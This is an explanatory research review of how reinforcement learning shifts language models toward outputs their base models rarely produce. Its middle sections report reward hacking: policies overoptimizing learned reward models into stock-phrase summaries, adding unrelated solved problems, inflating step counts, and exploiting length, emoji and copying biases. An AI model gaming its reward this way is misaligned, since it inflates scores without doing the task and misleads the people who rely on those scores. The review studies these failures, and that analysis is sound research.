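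Penalising wrong answers also helps rare outputs less than one might expect. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a policy has several likely tokens and an update penalises one of them, most of the freed probability goes to the other likely tokens. If wrong answers held 99.9 per cent of the probability and training removed them without changing the relative probabilities of the remaining outputs, a one-in-a-million output would rise to one in a thousand.

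They also compare how much one update changes the probability of the token it rewards. When the policy already gives that token a probability of $1-\epsilon$, the change is proportional to $\epsilon^2$. When the policy divides its probability among $N$ likely tokens, the change is proportional to

$$\frac1N\left(1-\frac1N\right)$$

With four likely tokens, the change is about 1,900 times as large as it is for a token at 99 per cent. This suggests that it may help to teach a model several ways to solve a problem before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers did this by fine-tuning a small Llama model on up to 64 of its own correct solutions to each school-level word problem, written with different problem-solving strategies. After reinforcement learning, the models prepared this way scored between 2.3 and 6.6 per cent higher at pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks than models given ordinary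 reinforcement learning. The result fits the theory, although the extra fine-tuning could have helped in other ways.

### Likely answers first, rarer ones later

Yao and colleagues use their formula to argue that a long training run can pass through two phases. Their example has three possible tokens: a common one that earns a reward, a rare one that earns a larger reward, and a common one that earns nothing. In the exploitation phase, the policy mostly samples the two common tokens. The rewarded one gains probability, the unrewarded one loses it, and the rare token's probability hardly changes.

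As the probability $\pi$ of the common rewarded token approaches 1, $1-\pi$ approaches zero and the probability grows more slowly. Most samples now contain that token, so its reward is close to the average. When the rare token occasionally appears, its reward is above the average, and the common token in the same group has a negative advantage. In the exploration phase, the rare token's probability therefore rises while the common token's falls. In the paper's simulation, which uses only two samples per update and a learning rate of 0.1, the common token's probability rises and then falls as the rare token replaces it.

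This is a plausible reason why short runs might narrow a model's range of answers while longer ones widen it. But it depends heavily on the rare token being better than the common one. With a pass-or-fail reward, two correct answers both earn 1, so once the common one dominates, nothing favours the other. The paper attributes differences among correct answers to the importance ratio, a correction for how much the policy has changed since it produced the samples. A more convincing source is that an unusual early step may lead to a correct answer more often than the usual one. The analysis also covers only a single token, with no KL penalty or limit on update size. The rare token still has to be sampled, and if its probability is one in a trillion, the exploration phase may never start within any realistic run.

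### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a more general result about how the amount of training needed depends on the starting probability. Their model is much simpler than a real language model. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights, which is similar to training only a network's last layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. The reward is 1 for that sequence and 0 for any other. They also assume a margin, meaning that some choice of weights gives every correct next token a logit at least $\gamma$ higher than the alternatives, provided the tokens before it are correct.

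If the base model gives the correct answer a probability of α, a variant of policy gradient can reduce the error on such prompts to ε with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\epsilon\right)$$

reward checks, leaving out logarithmic factors. They describe a prompt as on the base model's support if α shrinks no faster than a power of the answer's length, such as $1/N^2$. The cost then grows only polynomially with length. If the base model does no better than choosing tokens at random, α is $k^{-N}$ and the cost can be exponential. For 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, $1/N^2$ is about one in 16,000 and $k^{-N}$ is about $10^{-193}$. This use of "support" is different from both nominal support and empirical support, because it concerns how a probability shrinks as answers get longer.

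The barrier concerns the average error over all prompts. To get this error below 5 per cent, training has to succeed on some of the hardest 5 per cent of prompts. If the base model's chance of a correct answer is below $10^{-12}$ on all of those, the bound allows for more than $10^{12}$ checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, for some tasks that satisfy their assumptions, any learning algorithm that uses the base model and this kind of reward needs roughly this many checks, not only policy gradient. They also show that no method of pretraining can avoid the problem in general without enough labelled examples to make the base model's own error low.

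If the answer is checked after each token, the learner can try tokens at one position until the check passes and then move to the next. The worst-case number of tries then depends on $N$ times $k$, which is 4,096 in the example, instead of $k$ to the power $N$. This is the most extreme form of the partial-credit argument. This much help is unrealistic, because a checker that can judge every prefix of a unique answer will reveal that answer to anyone who tries all the tokens at each position.

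They tested the theory on an artificial task with the same values of $N$ and $k$. The prompts came from 32 clusters, and for four of these the pretrained model gave the correct answer a probability below $10^{-12}$. Training with a reward for the complete answer had improved none of the four after 4,000 updates with 1,024 samples each. This is unsurprising, because the chance that 4.1 million samples include an output that rare is at most about four in a million. Training with token-by-token rewards raised the average across the four clusters.

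The exponential scaling is a worst case, and real tasks may be much easier. Most problems have a correct answer that can be worded in many ways, so the relevant α is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Training also changes a real network's features, and what the network learns from easier prompts may help with harder ones. The paper's evidence from real models is limited. Qwen3-8B and its base model both failed all 64 attempts at some of 500 mathematics problems, but zero successes in 64 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of more than 4 per cent.

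### Changing the starting probability

If the starting probability matters this much, changing it while keeping the rest of the training the same should change the outcome. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using the exact "box of chocolates" line from the film *Forrest Gump* as the target. They made two modified versions of each of four Qwen models. They made one version more likely to produce the line by fine-tuning it on a mixture of 20 per cent this line and 80 per cent other film quotations, and the other less likely by training against the line. They then applied reinforcement learning to both versions and to the unmodified model, rewarding only outputs that contained the whole line and deducting reward for extra text.

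The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the line before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Raised: before | Raised: after | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

All four versions with a lowered probability stayed at zero. Among the unmodified models, Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 updates and then learned the line almost perfectly. The comparison within each model is the most useful, because the same network learned the line easily when its starting rate was 8 per cent or more. Qwen2-1.5B barely improved from a rate of about one in 320, which is far too common to count as "almost never", so the bottleneck can evidently stop a short run even when the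 output is not truly rare.

They then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. Qwen3-1.7B now reached 48.8 per cent instead of 10, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0 per cent instead of 0.71. But unmodified Qwen3-8B still never produced the line, and neither did any of the models with a lowered probability. Another weakness of edit distance is that an output can score well without ever matching the line.

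A similar experiment used one problem from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, which asks for the number of integer solutions to an equation. Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer, 117, in 3.9 per cent of 128 samples. Reinforcement learning raised this to 10.2 per cent when it rewarded only the final answer and to 92.2 per cent with the graded reward. For the graded reward, a 32-billion-parameter model judged which of five milestones each solution had reached. Later milestones were worth more, so that the policy would not gain much by stopping early. A version first fine-tuned on the correct answer rose from 26.6 per cent to about 86 per cent with either reward.

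The version that Clay and colleagues had trained to avoid the correct answer stayed at zero correct answers with both rewards, but its average graded reward rose to about 0.6. They interpret this increase as partial relearning. However, the scoring rule gave exactly 0.6 for the answer 118, which comes from forgetting to subtract one duplicated solution, and for reaching all five milestones without the right answer. The model may therefore have settled on a near miss, which is a risk of giving partial credit.

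They conclude that a good graded reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. Their results show only that graded rewards greatly helped models that already succeeded between 0.3 and 4 per cent of the time. None of the versions that started with zero successes learned the target, and these were the only versions in which the target might have been extremely rare. For the quotation, zero successes in 10,000 samples means a true rate below about one in 3,300.

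### High reward at very low KL

The formula for the best policy assumes that its denominator, the base model's average of $e^{R/\beta}$, is finite. It is infinite for every β if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with a heavy-tailed reward, for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that target on average while its KL from the base model stays within the limit.

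Suppose a trained model is almost identical to its base model, but produces outputs with scores above $t$ more often, with probability $c/t$. These outputs contribute at least $c$ to the average reward. For example, let the base model's chance of a score above $t$ be $1/t^2$, with $c=10$ and $t$ equal to one million. Training then raises that chance from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The average reward rises by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence from the base model is only 0.00015 nats. If the base model's chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising it to one in 100,000 would give a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

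The danger comes from errors in the reward. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of an output's real value and an error, and only the error has a heavy tail. A policy can then get an enormous learned reward from rare outputs with very large positive errors, while the real value of its outputs stays about the same as the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error and the value are independent and both have light tails, and the value has no upper limit, then the best policy's real value grows without limit as β approaches zero. They think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

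Their tests suggest that actual reward models have light tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a small reward model and 16,000 texts from Llama-7B-chat with a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, and both sets of scores looked approximately normal. They also searched adversarially for token sequences that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340 nats. Producing it in 1 per cent of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Selecting high-scoring outputs from the base model would raise the average reward much more at the same KL divergence.

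The effect can't arise when the reward has a fixed upper limit, as it does with ordinary pass-or-fail checks. Even with a heavy-tailed reward, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL and reward would both keep growing during training, and KL does grow in the experiments with learned rewards in the next section. In the example above, training would also have to find outputs with a base probability of one in a trillion. Random sampling would almost never find them unless the scores of more common outputs led the policy towards them.

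## Experiments with learned rewards

A side experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) is one of the clearest cases of reinforcement learning taking a model far from its starting point. In the main experiment, researchers at OpenAI successfully trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To find out how hard they could optimize a learned reward before it stopped being useful, they also trained some policies well past that point.

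### The 2020 summarization experiment

The base models had already learned from demonstrations. They were GPT-3-style networks with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, each between 24 and 48 tokens long. People then compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices by minimising

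$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_w$ is the summary of post $x$ that the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other summary, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one summary scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 88 per cent.

Stiennon and colleagues then used PPO to train the policy to maximise this score minus a KL penalty with coefficient β. They included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model learned from.

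This worked well with moderate settings. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those the Reddit users wrote 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only been fine-tuned on demonstrations.

For the side experiment, they trained policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using a range of penalties, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. The table shows three policies trained against that reward model and the most extreme one. The last column gives the number of draws at which best-of-n has the same KL.

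| Penalty β | KL from the base model, in nats | Best-of-n with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 120 draws |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 33,000 draws |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 490 million draws |
| much weaker, presumably | about 250 | 10^109 draws |

Human ratings rose with light optimization but fell with further optimization, even though the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with human preferences.

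Halving the penalty coefficient β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL fivefold, roughly as the formula for the best policy predicts. If the base model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, that policy has a KL of $s^2/2\beta^2$, so halving β quadruples it.

The policies that people liked also had KLs beyond the practical range of best-of-n. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy was at 18 nats and the 6.7-billion-parameter one at 14, and best-of-n would need about 3.3 million draws to reach even 14 nats. A KL this large therefore doesn't by itself mean that the text is bad.

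A large KL divergence from the base model doesn't show that best-of-n would need a correspondingly large number of draws to do equally well. Stiennon and colleagues found that when PPO and best-of-n reached the same average reward, people judged the summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was further from the base model. They don't give the data for this comparison, and their best-of-n experiments stopped at 2,048 draws, or 6.6 nats. The comparison therefore supports the view that PPO moves further from the base model than necessary to reach moderate rewards, but it is little evidence about what happens at 250 nats.

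### Stock phrases at 250 nats

The most extreme policy produced strange summaries. Its summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", described this as "negatively effecting" the lease, and ended with "pls halp".

The paper includes eight of these summaries, on subjects from gymnastics to self-harm scars, and they follow almost the same template. All eight contain three question marks followed by "negatively effecting", as well as "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise". Seven continue with "want change this dumbass", followed by what the writer is unhappy about. Four contain the invented verb "postponees".

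Stiennon and colleagues remark that the summaries are long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies but still convey the rough gist of the posts. The policy had learned a template that it filled with details from each post, such as the landlord and the fridge, or the roommate and the rent. This makes sense if the reward still depended on whether a summary matched its post, because a fixed string would then have scored lower on most posts.

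Some of the template may come from flaws that the researchers found in their reward models. They tested the models on summaries that they had made worse. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model gave a higher score to a summary with a needless "What should I do?" added at the end 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Both models were also biased towards longer summaries.

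The extreme policy's summaries are long, and nearly all end by asking for help. Requests for advice are common on Reddit, so the base model probably wrote them often, and the policy could have learned from the first batch that they scored well. More insistent requests may then have scored slightly higher, and this partial credit could have led the policy to the unwanted "pls halp". This reconstruction is only plausible, since the tests probably used later reward models, and it doesn't explain why misspellings scored well.

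The earlier calculation from the 250 nats suggests that this text is unusual for the base model, at 5 nats or more per token. But low probability under the base model does not make a summary bad. When people compared two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter base model, they chose the one that was more probable under that model 59 per cent of the time. For two summaries from the successful 6.7-billion-parameter policy, they chose the one that was more probable under the same 1.3-billion-parameter model only 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

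### A reward model in place of people

Human ratings are expensive, which limits how closely anyone can trace this rise and fall. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The researchers used 90 per cent of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then took GPT-3 models fine-tuned on demonstrations, optimized them against a proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

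They found that the gold score follows simple curves when plotted against $d$, the square root of the KL from the base model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The α term describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and the β term describes how quickly overoptimization cancels the improvement. Larger proxies had smaller values of β.

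Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. It returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. On these curves, a policy can go well past its peak and still have a higher gold score than the base model.

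Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 draws, or 6 nats, and it still fit when they later ran the experiment with 60,000 draws, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve has weaker support. They chose its form after seeing the data at larger distances, and it can't be right for very small distances because its slope at zero is infinite.

Without a penalty, the KL divergence of a reinforcement learning policy from the base model grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. A training run that reaches 10 nats after 100 steps would reach 250 nats after 500 steps if the quadratic trend continued. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats, and five times as many draws add only another 1.6 nats.

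This difference is why they warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score for the same gain in the gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

Gao and colleagues blame the decline in gold score mainly on text unlike anything the proxy had learned from, for which its scores no longer meant much, so their explanation is relevant to rare outputs. Random noise in the proxy's scores, independent of quality, would not explain the decline, because choosing high-scoring outputs would still improve quality, only more slowly. With normally distributed quality and noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of real improvement.

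But best-of-n also produced a rise and fall, and everything it returns is a sample from the base model. The published examples include answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", chosen by a small proxy with 12 million parameters. The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which is correct. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 was one about potholes, both wrong but in ordinary English. A drop in quality after optimization therefore doesn't show that the outputs can't be reached by sampling from the base model.

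In the same example, the gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, so the supposed ground truth also ranked a wrong answer higher. This is a weakness of the method, because the curves show how one reward model diverges from another, and reward models trained in similar ways may share mistakes that people would notice.

### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty may not solve the problem seen in the summaries at 250 nats. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalties and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base model, regardless of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the base model, which had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early.

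The penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL. This is expected in theory, because the best policy under a penalty is the one with the highest proxy score for its KL. The gold score was not measurably higher, so the gap between the two scores widened. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) cites their work as showing that the KL term alone is not enough to prevent reward hacking, the practice of raising the score without doing the task better. That is a fair reading, but stopping early still helps if one knows when to stop. A policy held to 10 nats of KL divergence from the base model can write summaries like those at 250 nats in every answer only if the base model already writes that kind of summary at least once in about 22,000 tries.

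An accident in an earlier OpenAI project shows what can go wrong within such a limit. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes experiments with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on books. In one task, the model continued a passage from a novel, and people rewarded positive and happy continuations. They were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative.

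A coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both reversed, training rewarded negative text while still keeping the policy close to natural language. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

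The KL penalty kept the English fluent but didn't stop the subject from changing, which isn't surprising because a change of subject needs few nats. If the base model continues a passage with explicit text once in 1,000 tries, making it do so every time takes 6.9 nats, and the researchers aimed for 10 nats in their ordinary sentiment runs. The account of the accident is a short anecdote and gives no rate for the base model, which had learned from a large collection of novels and may have written such text fairly often. The accident is therefore weak evidence about rare outputs, though it is good evidence about KL penalties.

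The same project published samples from policies trained without any penalty. One policy continued three different passages twice each and wrote the same thing all six times: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily easily!" Before reinforcement learning, the model had continued the same passages with ordinary sentences.

Another policy was trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictability, instead of the KL penalty. Its six continuations were all different, but they reused the same fragments, including "Love this ride" and repetitions of "prisingly". This comparison helps separate the effects of the two KL terms described earlier. Rewarding entropy was enough to keep the outputs varied, but keeping them readable evidently depended on the other term, which penalizes text that is improbable under the base model.

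Runs with the same penalty coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. The researchers therefore adjusted β during some runs, raising it when the KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below.

### Ordinary habits that become common

Learned rewards can also lead a policy to exploit something the base model already does. In the 2019 project's summarization experiments, after training on 60,000 human judgements, the policy copied 71 per cent of its sentences whole from the source when summarizing Reddit posts and 98 per cent when summarizing news articles. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

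Before training, GPT-2 copied the beginning of the post in 1.3 per cent of its Reddit summaries, compared with 28.3 per cent for the trained policy. For news articles, the rate rose from 10.4 to 77.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that the original model sometimes copied, that it was accurate when it did, and that training reinforced the copying. A behaviour with a base rate of 1.3 per cent will probably appear at least once in 200 samples, so best-of-n could easily have selected it.

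More recent reports contain examples that may be similar. *ScalePRM* (2025) studies process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. The researchers trained policies from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. Some policies attempted the given problem and then added an unrelated one that they could solve. The reward model scored the response as a whole and gave it full marks, even though the answer to the original problem was wrong.

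Other rewards in the same study led to other tricks. Two schemes that gave credit for individual steps produced solutions with more and more steps, and in one of them the reward rose with the number of steps throughout training. A third scheme reduced solutions to a single step. The researchers regard all of these as ways of raising the score by changing the structure of an answer without getting better at mathematics.

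These policies found flaws in their rewards, but the descriptions of their answers do not show that the base model rarely gave such answers. A model that has only learned to predict text may well continue to another problem after finishing one, as in the earlier example of questions about capital cities. Single-step solutions are probably not unusual either. Sampling Qwen2.5-Math-7B a few thousand times on the same problems and counting unrelated additions would show whether training made an existing behavior more common or produced something nearly new.

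The flaws that researchers now list as typical are similarly ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain short word sequences as patterns that policies exploit. Any modern chat model uses all of these to some extent. Putting emojis in every answer is a considerable change in a policy's behavior, but best-of-n sampling with a few dozen draws could often produce the same change.

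Huang, Xia and colleagues attribute much of the problem to reward models that stay fixed while the policy changes, so their method updates the reward model throughout training, using the policy's internal activations. Compared with ordinary training, it raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent on a benchmark of chat answers and by 6.3 per cent on Reddit summaries. This fits Gao and colleagues' account of why the gold score falls. Their curve also implies that splitting a run into three equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, should roughly double the gold score at the distance where a single-stage run would peak. This assumes that the fitted constants stay the same and that distances add up across stages, which Gao and colleagues had not tested.

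### Could best-of-n have found these outputs?

The template at 250 nats and the repeated string from the unpenalised policy are the obvious candidates for outputs that best-of-n can't reach. These papers don't estimate how often the base model would produce either kind of text.

The KL of 250 nats gives only a lower bound on how often the base model follows the template. If the policy follows it every time, the minimum KL given earlier for making a behaviour certain implies that the base model does so with a probability of at least $e^{-250}$, or about one in $10^{109}$. The true probability could be far higher, because the 250 nats also include the policy's choices of wording within the template.

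The template's wording makes it hard to believe that the base model gave it a high probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the template has five distinctive parts and that the base model produces each one 1 time in 1,000, given the parts before it. The whole template then has a probability of $10^{-15}$. At a million summaries a second, it would take about 30 years on average to sample one example, which puts the template out of reach in practice. Producing it routinely with best-of-n would take that much sampling for every new summary.

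The search would be even harder at a temperature of 0.7, which Stiennon and colleagues used for their best-of-n candidates, because that temperature makes rare misspellings rarer.

Best-of-n would probably need far fewer than $10^{109}$ draws to reach the same reward, whether or not it produced the same text, because reinforcement learning uses KL inefficiently. If the policy needed ten times as much KL as best-of-n for a given score, its 250 nats would correspond to 25 nats of best-of-n, or about 200 billion draws. If it needed four times as much, best-of-n would take about $10^{27}$ draws. These ratios are guesses, and either number of draws is impractical. The outputs that best-of-n found might also exploit other flaws in the reward model and never resemble the template.

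The 2019 project came close to measuring this limit directly. In a preliminary experiment, the reward was the output of a classifier that judged whether a text was positive, so the researchers could calculate the best possible policy's reward at each KL. They drew many continuations from the base model and reweighted them using the formula for the best policy. At low KL, this showed that their trained policies fell somewhat short of the best. At higher KL, they could not draw enough samples for the calculation, but the trained policies continued to gain reward.

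This result is useful because the reward was the same for both. The policies earned rewards in a region that a large sample from the base model could not represent. The reward curve can't show whether their text there was bizarre or just very cheerful.

Better measurements wouldn't be very hard to make if the models were still available. Researchers could make the perplexity comparison described earlier, between the policy's text and the base model's own summaries. They could also measure the distribution of reward scores over, say, a million base-model samples. If the template scored only a little above the best sample, best-of-n could nearly match its reward. If it scored far above, they would have to extrapolate the distribution's tail to estimate how many draws best-of-n would need.

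The most informative measurement would be the probability that the base model writes any summary fitting the template. Counting examples fails when that probability is $10^{-15}$, but researchers could estimate it in stages. They would sample summaries from the base model until some contained the template's first distinctive part. They would then sample many continuations of those, keep the ones that reached the second part, and repeat the process for each later part. The product of the success rates estimates the probability of the whole template. If each stage succeeds one time in 1,000, tens of thousands of samples per stage are enough for a rough estimate. Repeating the procedure on policies saved at 4, 9 and 19 nats would show whether the stock phrases developed gradually from something the base model already wrote, or appeared only after training had made other strange text common.

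## Experiments with automatically checked answers

Training with automatically checked answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, provides the strongest evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning generally moves models to outputs their base models almost never sample. Researchers have sampled base models hundreds or thousands of times per problem and counted the correct answers. On standard benchmarks, the base model usually solves a problem at least once.

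### Pass@k curves that cross

Most later studies respond to a comparison by Yue and colleagues. For mathematics, they compared models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model with the base models themselves, which were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also tested coding models and a model that reads images, all of which had been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. They drew 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

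The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. DAPO-32B and a smaller model, Oat-Zero-7B, started nearly 30 per cent ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as k increased.

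Curves cross like this when training makes some problems much easier and others harder. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the easy one in 30 per cent of tries and the hard one in 1 per cent, while the trained model solves the easy one in 95 per cent and the hard one never. With one try per problem, the trained model averages 47.5 per cent and the base model 15.5 per cent. With eight or more tries, the base model scores higher, and with 500 it scores nearly 100 per cent while the trained model stays at 50.

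In two comparisons, the trained model solved at most one problem that its starting model didn't. It would solve many such problems if reinforcement learning often led to solutions outside the base model's reach. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems from LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed and missed four that its starting model solved.

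Yue and colleagues also tracked one training run over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training step | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
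| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even on the problems the model trained on, its single-try accuracy quadrupled while its coverage, the share of problems it could solve at all, fell. On new problems, single-try accuracy rose 3.2 points over the last 300 training steps, while coverage fell 4.4 points.

The narrowing is not universal, though. In the same setup, three of the six algorithms tested solved slightly more of the new problems than the base model did with 256 tries. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, all six solved slightly more than the base model, at 96.4 to 97.4 per cent against 96.2. The base model might have overtaken them with more tries, but with 256 the differences are tiny, and only the longer GRPO run shows a clear loss.

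They also tested whether the trained model's solutions were unlikely under the base model. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random, sampled 16 solutions to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version, and computed the perplexity of all of them under the base model. The trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the base model's perplexity range, so they were, if anything, more predictable than the base model's usual output. The summaries at 250 nats were instead less predictable. This test gives no sign that training produced strange text, but it covers only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a few unlikely but decisive ones.

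### Gains and losses, problem by problem

Wu and colleagues sorted each question into four categories by whether the starting model and the trained model solved it at least once. A question is preserved if both did, gained if only the trained model did, lost if only the starting model did, and out of reach if neither did. For mathematics, they mostly drew 8,192 answers per question, or 4,096 for the 14-billion-parameter models. For other subjects, they drew 2,048 or 1,024.

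| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5B) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 (1B), mathematics only, 256 tries | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
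| OVR-7B, visual mathematics only | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, a pattern Wu and colleagues call an invisible leash. For most of these models, gains make up at most 2 per cent of the problems the trained model solves.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. If two models had the same success rate on every question, sampling would still put a few questions in the gained category and about as many in the lost one. A split as uneven as 16 to 23 would occur by chance about a third of the time, and one as uneven as 83 to 104 about one time in seven, but one as uneven as 36 to 163 would almost never occur.

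The starting models also solved many more questions than they failed, so they had more to lose than to gain. ProRL's starting model, for example, solved 2,563 and failed 841. Version 2 of ProRL lost 7 per cent of the solved questions and gained 6 per cent of the failed ones. For OLMo-2 both figures are 12 per cent, and for Phi-4 and both AceReason models the percentage gained is larger than the percentage lost. So the totals don't show that reinforcement learning is more likely to remove solutions than to add them, but they do show that it added very few on these benchmarks.

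Longer training can undo early gains. Wu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it about every 30 steps with 256 tries per question. At step 30, it solved 13 olympiad problems that it had failed before training, but failed 22 that it had previously solved. By step 300, those counts were 5 and 61.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once with DAPO and once by fine-tuning on worked solutions. On Minerva, DAPO gave better single-try accuracy than fine-tuning, at 41 per cent against 36. With 256 tries, the fine-tuned model solved 67 per cent of problems, the base model 63 and the DAPO model 55. The model could therefore learn to solve more problems from this data, but it didn't do so in this run of reinforcement learning.

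### Problems chosen because base models fail

Standard benchmarks leave little room for gains, because base models already solve nearly every problem on them with enough tries. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of problems that base models fail to solve.

They began with 53,682 problems from two public collections and kept those with whole-number answers, which a program can check reliably. They then discarded any that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in 16 tries and took a random sample of the rest. To remove problems with wrong answer keys, they kept only those where o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two much stronger OpenAI models, reproduced the listed answer. After they removed duplicates of existing benchmarks, 184 problems remained. They drew 1,024 answers per problem from each of 21 open models. On 181 of the problems, at least one model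 failed every try, and on 41, all 11 base models did.

The problems are ordinary high-school competition questions that aren't especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated their difficulty at a median of 4 out of 10. One problem is to count the different sequences of breaks that reduce a 5-by-5 chocolate bar to its centre square.

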